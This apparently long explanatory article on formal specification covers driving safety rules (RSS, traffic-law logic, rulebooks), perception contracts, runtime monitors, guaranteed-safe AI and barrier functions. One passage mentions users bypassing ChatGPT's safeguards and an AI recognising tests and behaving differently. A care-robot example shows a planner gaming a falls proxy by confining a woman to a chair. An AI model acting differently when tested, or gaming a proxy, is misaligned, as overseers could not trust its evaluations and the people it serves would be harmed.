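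*3DGen* compares two specifications by using a solver to search for a message that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such message in either direction, the two are equivalent. The researchers ran this search on eight formats for which the system had produced more than one specification that passed its tests. For seven of them, at least two of the specifications differed. One specification for ARP, a protocol that finds devices on a local network, wrongly allowed extra data at the end of a message, an error that no test had covered. An engineer could use the same search to see which messages a proposed change would affect.

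Most software has no equivalent. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) lists the links between English requirements, formal specifications, code and tests as an open problem, because they are hard to maintain as a system develops. If the dressing robot's limit changed from 30 seconds to 20, someone would need those links to find everything that relied on the old number.

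### People and AI agents as specifiers

Ordinary engineers are often unwilling to write specifications. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to introduce verification tools at the defence company BAE Systems. The engineers were reluctant to learn new annotation languages and had no documented requirements for individual functions. In one trial, a five-line program that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation. The postcondition required only that the result be greater than 0, although the correct answer is 45. Most of the other lines helped the prover with the loop. AI can now write many such lines, which removes some of the engineers' objection, but it can't supply requirements that nobody has documented.

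At the 2025 seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented a comparison of people and AI agents on the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones and turning informal requirements into increasingly formal descriptions. The agents wrote specifications with correct syntax, but they fixed details too early, lost track of context, and let the meanings of terms drift. One early mistake could then spread through everything that followed. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". The people reformulated the problem several times and settled what the terms meant before writing anything formal.

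These results are preliminary, and his summary doesn't give the number of participants or name the AI models. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, the faults he describes differ from the errors that the studies of short functions measured, because a test of one postcondition can't show whether a term keeps its meaning throughout a long document.

Beg and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that language models were more reliable at writing single assertions than full contracts, which require an understanding of how several parts interact.

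A working group at the seminar concluded that encouraging non-experts to describe a field with the help of AI is a bad idea, because they can't judge the answers. It recommended that experts use AI to get started and to find cases they had overlooked. In a hospital, then, triage nurses should work with the AI themselves, but they would also need to understand the formal result or trust a translation of it.

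### Whether specification is under-researched

The seminar's organizers concluded that researchers have worked extensively on tools that take specifications as input, but relatively little on how to write and maintain specifications. Lahiri calls for sustained investment in this problem.

The first explanation is that proofs used to take the most work, so researchers concentrated on them. This is plausible for projects like seL4, whose proof took 20 person-years, but much less convincing for model checking. Rozier reports that preparing the inputs for one analysis of an air traffic control system took over 100 person-hours, while the model checker ran for less than 10 hours. A later study needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which took about 135 hours of computing. The preparation included modelling the system as well as writing requirements, so these figures overstate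 the time spent on specifications. Even so, Rozier was already calling specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in 2016, before AI could write long proofs.

The second explanation is that progress on proofs is easier to measure. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, so researchers can compare provers and train AI models without relying on anyone's opinion. There is no equivalent check for whether a specification is right. Beg and colleagues identify the lack of standard datasets with known answers as a major obstacle, and the 80 faulty references in *CLEVER* show how hard such datasets are to build. This is probably the strongest of the three explanations, because it also predicts the new research's main focus on short functions with test cases.

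The third explanation is that specifying is partly social work. The PDF Association had to get companies to agree on what a viewer should do, and a researcher who spends years on such negotiations may have few publishable results. This is plausible, but none of these authors offers data for it.

Researchers have studied specification for decades, so the claim of neglect is clearly too broad if it means that they have ignored it. Z dates from the 1970s, and TLA+ and Alloy from the 1990s. Jackson and Zave also studied how requirements relate to machines in the 1990s, and requirements engineering has had its own conferences since 1993. In 2016 Rozier listed six ways of obtaining specifications, including training designers to write them and extracting them from existing code. Beg and colleagues reviewed research on AI-written specifications in 2025, and further tests followed in 2026, including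 those by Agarwal, Misu and Amster with their colleagues.

Some funding is also dedicated to these tools. Schmidt Sciences supports Atlas Computing, which Evan Miyazono started, to build an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications of code, according to the foundation's *Evan Miyazono*. In the Foresight Institute talk *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications*, Miyazono said he would love to see a great interface for developing specifications. The BAE trial was part of a DARPA programme to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers, and Britain's research agency ARIA has planned similar tools for people working with AI.

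Nobody in this debate offers a count of papers or a total for funding, so it isn't possible to say what share of formal methods research goes to specification. Chechik and colleagues report the judgement of the people at their seminar, and Schmidt Sciences doesn't state the size of its grant. Specialists who call for more work in their own field also stand to benefit if others agree.

There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that little research has been done on how people write, understand and maintain specifications. At the seminar, Maoz gave the examples of ready-made patterns for temporal formulas and tools that find the smallest set of conflicting requirements. Researchers have long offered both, but there is very little research on whether either is easy to learn or use. Another group at the seminar found that the field has no shared definition of a good specification and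 that universities rarely teach validation. Cunha and colleagues describe the human side of formal methods as mostly unexplored.

Several experiments on people used short functions, single formulas or beginners' exercises. Maoz and Ringert's participants wrote whole specifications, and Castillo-Effen's worked on a drone design, but neither study's summary describes a check, years later, of which clauses had been wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues spent ten weeks on a realistic set of requirements, with two researchers and two experts, but did not systematically record how many points needed clarification or how the answers changed the specification.

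## Contracts for machines that perceive and move: the case of driving

Driving seems to be one of the easier physical tasks to specify, because countries already have written traffic rules, courts have interpreted many of them, and everyone agrees that cars shouldn't hit people. But a contract for an automated car still has to state what distance is too close, which rule takes priority when two conflict, and what the car must be able to detect.

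*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the company Mobileye, proposes a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which guarantees that the car never causes an accident. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the car will never be in an accident, which the contract can't do. The paper gives the example of a car in the middle of a busy motorway with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves, the car in the middle may have nowhere to go, and the only way to rule this out is never to leave the car park.

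Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Under its five rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

One reason to seek a proof of safety is that testing takes too long. An hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a thousandth of that risk, and confirming it would take around 30 billion miles of test driving. If engineers then changed one line of the planning software, they would have to repeat the tests.

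### Deriving a safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up until it reacts. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the rear car's reaction time, a its maximum acceleration, b the minimum braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B the front car's maximum braking.

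1. During the reaction time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v covers v²/2b before it stops. The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b.
3. The front car covers v_f²/2B before it stops.
4. The gap must be at least as long as the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

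If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the points where the cars stop is enough because the front car brakes harder, so once the rear car is faster, the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

In this example, both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The four terms are then 12.5, 0.4, 87.8 and 39.1, so the safe distance is 61.6 metres. The table shows how changing one of these numbers affects that distance.

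| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 90.9 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react | 85.4 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 69.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 100.7 m |

The reaction time matters for cars that send some of their computing to a remote server. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) assesses this design with RSS.

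When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a *proper response*. After at most the reaction time ρ, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car goes step by step, like the one for the warehouse robot. If the gap is safe now, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is next safe. Strauss and Mitsch checked this in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. Their proof covers every controller that stays within the limits, so engineers can choose how the car drives when the gap is safe.

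The braking rate b is an environment assumption about the tyres, brakes and road. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 61.6 metres, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 48 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it assumed stronger braking. A gap of 91 metres would have prevented the collision, but choosing that gap requires knowing how slippery the road is.

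B is even harder to know, because the rear car can't inspect the front car's brakes. A higher value of B makes the assumption safer but the driving slower. If the rear car assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would have to leave its full stopping distance between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these numbers, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

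Even with moderate values, the distances are cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) points out that they can be longer than a car needs to avoid a collision, because they assume a slow reaction and weak braking. A gap of 62 metres at 90 km/h is about two and a half seconds of driving, and on a busy road other drivers would probably move into it.

Other critics object to the emphasis on blame. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) cites the complaint that RSS keeps a car from causing accidents rather than from being in them. The fifth rule partly answers this by requiring the car to avoid accidents that others cause. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adds that RSS would assign responsibility problematically if a car departed from the proper response in a way that helped other road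 users.

### Three formal versions of one rule

German law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Researchers have formalized this rule in several ways. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks the decisions of language models that drive, uses a formula like the one above but omits acceleration during the reaction time. *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking road safety rules, requires a time to collision of more than 2 seconds, calculated as the gap divided by the closing speed.

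| Formal rule | Smallest gap allowed when both cars drive at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| Time to collision above 2 seconds | Any gap at all |
| German law, as formalized in *SanDRA* | 51.6 m |
| RSS | 61.6 m |

The first rule allows two cars travelling at the same speed to be one metre apart, because the gap between them is not shrinking. It detects only collisions that are already developing, while the other two rules also account for collisions that might start at any moment. All three are precise enough for a proof, but a car that provably obeys the first could still be driving far too close to the car ahead.

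In *MakSafe*, whether a car is judged safe also depends on what it does next. In one example, a car has to choose between two lanes. The left lane is safe because the car ahead is moving at the same speed, but choosing the right lane would put a different vehicle in front and break the 2-second rule. A specification therefore has to apply to manoeuvres, since the same position can be safe for one and unsafe for another.

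### Traffic law in temporal logic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic. Each rule has the form

□(premise → conclusion)

The premise describes when the rule applies, with any exceptions negated. For example, the ban on passing on the right applies when the car is not in an acceleration lane, not in a lane that branches off, and not in dense traffic.

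One rule allows drivers to overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the other vehicle. To formalize it, the team had to decide three things that the law leaves open:

- **What overtaking is.** An earlier formalization required a driver to change lanes, pass and return. German courts count passing alone, and the team followed them.
- **How much faster is enough.** A court had set 10 km/h for lorries. The team found no figure for cars, so they used the same one.
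- **How long the advantage must last.** The team required it until the car is in front.

The resulting formula is

□( (behind ∧ ○(behind U left U in-front)) → (faster U in-front) )

where "faster" means faster by at least 10 km/h. In words, if the car is behind another vehicle, then to its left, then in front of it, it must be faster the whole time until it is in front.

Read literally, the formula forbids some overtaking that hardly anyone would call illegal, because its premise is already true while the car is still following. A driver who follows a lorry for a minute at the lorry's speed, then pulls out and passes it 30 km/h faster, has broken the formal rule. Correcting the formula would require deciding when overtaking starts, which is a fourth choice that the law doesn't make.

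The team also had to define "dense traffic" numerically, and in their tests they used eight or more other vehicles within 20 metres. On two lanes, that many cars fit only if they are a few metres apart, so the exception covers near-standstill traffic but not ordinary heavy traffic.

Formalizing the rules also exposed a contradiction. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. The law doesn't state that merging in turn is an exception. Esterle and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify this, much as the PDF Association did for images with two widths.

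The team then checked the formulas against recordings of real traffic at one German and one Chinese merging point. Drivers in the German recording were too close to the vehicle in front about 8% of the time, compared with about 4% in the Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. These rates are much higher than in an earlier study of the same distance rule, because Esterle and colleagues included a reaction time of 1 second. The recordings can't show whether the drivers were careless or the formula was too strict.

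Writing such formulas by hand is slow. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project on unmanned aircraft that formalized three short passages from Britain's Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. They consider it impractical to formalize the whole document, and some requirements, such as those that refer to a pilot's skill, can't yet be formalized.

Language models can help turn traffic law into requirements for driving systems. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small model match each one to the driving situations it covers. Without training for the task, the model found 96% of the right situations, but only 19% of the situations it chose were right. For instance, it tended to match any provision that mentioned traffic lights to crossings. With a short trained prompt for each of 227 types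 of situation, 76% of its choices were right, and it still found 95% of the right situations. The system derives requirements as sentences rather than formulas, so a phrase like "substantially higher" still needs a number.

### Rulebooks for rules that conflict

Sometimes a car can't obey every rule. If an object lies in its lane and the car can't stop in time, it must either hit the object or cross a solid line. A contract that forbids both can't be met in that situation, and it doesn't specify which rule to break.

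In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) present a method they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a score r(x). The score is 0 if the outcome obeys the rule, and it is higher for worse violations. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit, and for a rule against hitting people, it might be the energy of the impact. Braking then still improves the score when the car can no longer avoid the collision, because it reduces that energy.

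A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. The ranking can be partial, so two rules may have no order between them. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible paths.

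| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Short |
| Swing out | No | Yes | No | Long |
| Swing out widely | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose "don't be blocked" ranks highest, "keep the path short" ranks lowest, and staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle aren't ranked against each other. Stopping is then the worst option, and swinging out is better than swinging out widely. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or swing out. Ranking lane keeping above clearance would make it squeeze past, and the reverse ranking would make it swing out.

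Censi and colleagues regard the lack of order between some rules as useful freedom for engineers. It may also mean that nobody has made a difficult decision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) leaves the rules for property safety and animal safety unordered, but a car that has to choose between hitting a fence and hitting a dog will in effect rank them.

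The ranking can also reflect a view about blame. Suppose the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming car in the other. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the object. Censi and colleagues state that this captures the idea behind RSS. Under a rulebook that treated all collisions alike, the car would compare the damage instead, so someone has to choose which rulebook to use.

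In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well a rulebook agrees with people. They formalized 19 rules, but because these can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, they ranked seven groups of rules instead. They compared the rulebook's rankings with a public dataset of people's choices between pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic situations. The rulebook ranked the majority's choice higher in about 81% of pairs. That is close to the best one could expect, because a typical individual agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

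Small changes in wording affected the results. The original rule about driving on the correct side of the road applied to the whole car. When the team changed it to apply only to the car's centre, the rulebook's ranking changed for 69 pairs, and a different rule decided the result in 171 cases. Overall agreement with people fell by only two percentage points.

The best ranking also depended on the situation. In one case, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook ranked a swerve higher because it gave them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a swerve would be hard to predict. When the team adjusted the ranking for each situation, agreement rose to about 86%. But the team tested those rankings on the same judgements it had fitted them to. A car on the road would also have to recognize which situation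 it was in before it could use the right ranking.

### No formula for a pedestrian

All these rules refer to lanes, distances or pedestrians, but a car's camera supplies only pixels. LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, including people with umbrellas, people in wheelchairs and children half hidden behind a van. A formula that did this would itself be a perfect detector and make the network unnecessary. Local robustness avoids the problem only by comparing the network's answer for one image with its answer for a similar image.

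Engineers can instead specify the whole car and leave the detector without a specification. Ekaterina Komendantskaya argued that the requirements for the whole system are often known. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) applied such a requirement to a simulated cruise control in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. The car had to stay in its lane and not hit the car in front, across 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

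All 54 runs were safe when the simulator gave the controllers the true distances, but only the nine runs in clear weather were safe when the distances came from a camera and two neural networks. The team chose five kinds of bad weather for the other runs, so the failure rate isn't typical of ordinary driving. The comparison still shows that the failures came from errors in perception rather than from the controllers.

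But this test doesn't show what happens in kinds of weather it didn't include, and its results are only as reliable as the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. A simulator may match reality for one version of the driving software but fail to model how human drivers react when a new version does something odd that confuses them.

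A *perception contract* limits the detector's error without defining what it should see. Write x for the true state of the car and its surroundings, e for conditions such as fog, and h(x, e) for the detector's output. R is a set of safe states in which a controller with perfect information could keep the car. The contract M gives, for each state x, a set M(x) of acceptable outputs. It must satisfy two conditions:

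- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every e that the contract covers, h(x, e) ∈ M(x).
- **Correctness:** for every x in R, any output in M(x) leads the controller to an action that keeps the car in R.

The warehouse robot already had a contract of this kind, in which M(d) was all readings within 0.5 metres of d. Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the car's motion. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues computed the largest sets of outputs that kept a car in its lane and checked the result with a program analyser. They then measured how often the detector's real outputs fell inside these sets. In some conditions over 90% did, but in others far fewer did.

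Miao and colleagues use the contract while the car is driving. Their software estimates all the states that could have produced a given output and acts on the most dangerous one. If the detector reports 40 metres but the true distance could be anything from 30 to 45, the car behaves as if it were 30. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and lengthened those journeys by only 2.8% on average.

A theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always among the estimated ones, a condition called conformance. On test data the condition held 91.2% of the time, and the team traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when it didn't. The main objection to perception contracts is that conformance depends on cameras, weather and a large neural network, and so far researchers can only measure it, not prove it. For a car that processes ten images a second, 91.2% would mean almost one miss a second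 on average, though most misses do no harm.

Statistics can make the measurement more precise. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) derives an error limit for each region of the state space that holds with a chosen probability. These limits depend on new images resembling the ones used to compute them. Looking for the conditions that break a contract can also be useful in itself. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues analyzed an aircraft that lands by camera and found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe.

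Another approach puts a learned component into the formula. Suppose a second network, called sign, estimates how likely it is that an image shows a stop sign. Engineers can then write

for every image x: if sign(x) ≥ 0.9, then the car brakes

and try to prove it about the driving network. The formula is precise, and a verifier can treat both networks as one. But it requires only that the two networks agree. If neither recognizes a stop sign covered in snow, the proof succeeds and the car drives on. Rulebooks allow something similar, since Censi and colleagues let engineers learn a rule's violation score from data.

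Proofs about a network also have to fit into a proof about the car. Komendantskaya and her colleagues developed Vehicle, a specification language, for this purpose. An engineer states a property once, in ordinary units such as metres, and software translates it into queries for a neural-network verifier, a goal for training, and a statement that a proof assistant can use. In a standard example, a small network steers a car in a crosswind, with a proof that the car stays on the road. The network receives position readings, not images, so the example doesn't require a definition of what a road looks like.

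Finally, researchers can model which images the camera could produce. Hsieh and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a generative network, which produces artificial images, to help replace the camera and detector with a simpler network that goes straight from the vehicle's state to the estimate. A verifier then has a few numbers to consider instead of hundreds of thousands. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) needs no learned model. It calculates how much each pixel can change as objects in the scene move, and from that how far the vehicle can go wrong. Both methods prove something about real images only if the model includes them. A model of moving objects doesn't cover fog, and a network trained on pictures without wheelchairs may never produce an image of one.

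### Monitors and fallback controllers

Nobody can prove all these assumptions in advance, but engineers can check some of them while the car is driving. Sifakis doubted that learned components could be verified, and concluded that some of an autonomous system's correctness has to come from adapting as it runs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey, likewise finds that checks before deployment are often not enough.

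A common design has three parts. A main controller, which may be a neural network without any proof, normally drives the car. A much simpler fallback controller is proven to keep the car safe if it takes over in certain states. A monitor watches the car and switches to the fallback before the car leaves those states. RSS fits this design well because the monitor can compare the gap with d and the fallback can brake.

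The emergency brake in *ScenicProver* uses a filter that checks the main controller's commands before they reach the car, and a proof in Lean establishes that the filter is safe. The main controller's contract is empty, so the controller may do anything. The proof does not cover cases where the sensors fail to provide an accurate distance, and engineers test these in simulation until they reach 99.9% confidence.

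Monitors can also check the mathematical model. Strauss and Mitsch used a method called ModelPlex, which turns the model in a proof into a formula about two successive measurements. If the car's move from one to the next is possible in the model, the proof applies to the new state. Otherwise, the model was wrong about something, and the guarantee no longer applies.

What happens then depends on the assumption. Return to the two cars with a gap of 61.6 metres.

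| Failed assumption | What the monitor detects | What the fallback can do |
|---|---|---|
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | The hard braking, once it has begun | Braking at 4 m/s² is no longer enough, but 4.4 is |
| The road allows braking at only 3 m/s² | Perhaps nothing until the car brakes | It needs the same grip, so it fails too |
| The detector misses the front car | An empty road | The monitor never activates it |

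In the first row, the guarantee no longer holds, but a car on a dry road would probably still stop in time. In the last row, a monitor that uses the same camera as the main controller repeats the controller's mistake. A separate radar would help, provided that the same fog or dirt doesn't affect both sensors.

Braking to a stop isn't always a safe fallback. Jian and colleagues mention reports of a driverless Waymo taxi that stopped illegally and blocked emergency crews, and of a Baidu robotaxi that stopped in a junction and caused long queues. A car that stops whenever it is unsure can satisfy a "no collisions" rule while breaking several others.

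### What regulations and safety cases require

Driving regulation relies mainly on other kinds of evidence. Jian and colleagues write that oversight of automated cars in 2026 is still catching up, through mandatory incident reports, investigations, recalls and pilot tests.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2017 that a car with neither could still make a dangerous decision, and that no standard covered such decisions. Two standards have since addressed the gap. IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but does not set their values. UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A proof can be part of that evidence, but neither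 standard requires one.

A proof also can't make a safety case by itself if the target is a rate, such as one fatal accident in a billion hours. Suppose a proof rules out rear-end collisions as long as the car can brake at 4 m/s². If the road is too slippery for that once in 10,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those occasions is fatal, slippery roads alone will lead to a fatal accident every 10 million hours on average, a hundred times the target rate. The manufacturer would need measurements of real roads to know either frequency.

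## Guarantees proposed for advanced AI in the physical world

A safety case for a car combines proofs with measurements of real roads. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of powerful AI systems to provide evidence of a similar standard. The 17 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

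They use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for systems that come with three things:

- **A world model**, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

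In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is the domain knowledge W and the safety specification expresses the requirement R. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier may check each proposed action before it takes effect.

The formal definition starts with the *policy* π, the rule by which the system chooses an action from what it has observed so far. For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ then gives every policy and world model a number

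ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1

and the verifier computes this number or a range that contains it. The system qualifies if the result is within permitted limits. For the warehouse robot, ψ might be the probability of hitting nobody for a year, and the limit might be at least 0.9999.

The model gives a set of distributions because people are uncertain in two ways, which researchers call Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. If engineers know that a pump fails once in a thousand starts (Bayesian), one distribution is enough. If they know only that it fails less than once in a hundred (Knightian), the model has to include every rate up to that limit, and the verifier has to allow for the worst of them.

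Two conditions in the definition are very demanding. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should be conservative where possible.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The levels in this table are theirs, but the examples are not.

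| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A language model trained only to continue text |
| 1 | The impressions of human judges | People rating a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | An AI judge applying a written rule |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | The safe following distance in RSS |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | "If the sign network reports a stop sign, the car brakes" |
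| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The security definitions for Signal's code, if people have checked every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties | seL4's functional specification, though only for a kernel |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | None |

The working examples for machines that act in the physical world are at levels 3 and 4. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several applications that would need much more. Their household robot should clean, fetch things and ensure that no harm comes to anyone, and their "climate agent" should keep the climate stable and ecosystems healthy. Nobody has yet turned these English requirements into formulas.

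Level 7 may be impossible even in principle, because people disagree about what they want.

World models and verifiers also have their own scales. The scale for world models runs from assumptions hidden in training data, through models that experts have fully audited, to specifications that hold in every possible world. A single system can mix these levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

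### Why "never give harmful advice" resists formalization

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet that makes them dizzy. If the specification defines harmful advice by its results, the verifier needs a world model that covers this person's heart, their other medicines and whether they will follow the advice.

The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful. The verifier then needs no model of the heart, but it needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult for black-box models. A chatbot with mistaken medical beliefs could also meet this specification while giving dangerous advice.

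Dalrymple and colleagues add that "harm" is a *vague predicate*, a term with borderline cases that people disagree about. If the tablet makes every patient dizzy but prevents a stroke in one in fifty, doctors may disagree about whether stopping it would be harmful.

Their appendix offers a definition based on causes. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and there is a *default* utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An act causes harm if

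- it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default, and
- a different act would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose stopping the tablet leads to a utility of 0.6, and seeing a doctor would have led to 0.9. The advice to stop was harmful if the default utility is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The formula is precise, but somebody still has to choose the default and the utilities, and this choice decides the borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to use in a complex world model.

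Engineers often replace a vague term with a *proxy*, a related quantity that they can measure. For example, a robot that looks after an elderly woman might count her falls.

| Plan | Falls a year | Strength she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Let her walk alone | 4 | Little |
| Walk beside her | 1 | Little |
| Keep her in a chair | 0 | Most |

Of the first two plans, the one with fewer falls also does less harm. But a robot that searches for the plan with the fewest falls will choose the chair, and for that plan the number of falls is a poor proxy for harm. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A more capable planner makes the problem worse because it considers more plans, including ones the engineers never imagined.

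Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so it gains nothing by exceeding them. If the limit is one fall a year, walking beside the woman is good enough. But the chair also meets this limit, and a robot that also minimizes electricity use would choose it. The people writing the specification therefore have to think of the chair and forbid it as well.

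Learning people's preferences from their behaviour has a similar weakness, because different preferences can explain the same behaviour even with unlimited data. A man who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or fear lifts. A robot that infers the wrong reason could plan badly for him if he breaks his leg.

Some useful specifications avoid the word "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues give three examples: a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted region or for a limited time. These examples come from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who proposed *provably compliant systems* in 2023. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, prove from physics that each meets its specification, and combine them into larger systems with proofs of their own.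 The hardware would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it.

Proofs that cover the hardware could rule out memory attacks such as Rowhammer, but they would still depend on assumptions about the outside world. For example, a chip designed to work in only one country has to determine its location, and if it relies on satellite signals, somebody could fake them.

### Barrier functions and learned certificates

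Verifiers don't have to follow every possible future step by step. One common shortcut is a *barrier function*, a certificate that a system never enters an unsafe state. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x and has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) is below 0 in every starting state.
2. B(x) is above 0 in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) is exactly 0, it is falling, whatever the controller and the surroundings do within their limits.

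If B changes smoothly over time, it can't get from below 0 to above 0 without reaching 0 on the way up. The third condition rules that out, so the system never becomes unsafe.

Suppose a neural network controls how fast a battery charges. Charging heats the battery by h degrees a minute, where h is between 0 and 4. A fan cools it in proportion to the difference between its temperature T and the room's 20 degrees:

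rate of change of T = h − 0.1 × (T − 20)

The battery starts at between 20 and 50 degrees and is unsafe at 70 or more. Take B(T) = T − 65.

1. At the start, T is at most 50, so B is at most −15.
2. In an unsafe state, T is at least 70, so B is at least 5.
3. B is 0 when T is 65. The fan then removes 4.5 degrees a minute and charging adds at most 4, so the temperature is falling by at least half a degree a minute.

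The battery therefore never reaches 65 degrees. This holds however the network chooses h, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But the fan must cool at its full rate. If dust halves that rate, the fan removes only 2.25 degrees a minute when the battery is at 65 degrees, and the battery can heat up to almost 100.

This example has one variable, and a person can find B by hand. A drone's state includes its position, speed, tilt and rotation, and a suitable B may be too complicated for anyone to write down. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan for the British agency ARIA, recommends training neural networks to serve as such certificates. A typical method works as follows:

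1. Train a network B to meet the conditions on a sample of states.
2. Have a verifier search all the states for one where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the sample and train again.
4. If it proves that there are none, B is a valid certificate.

Nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier checks the result. But the verifier uses techniques like those for checking image classifiers, so it may run out of time on a large network.

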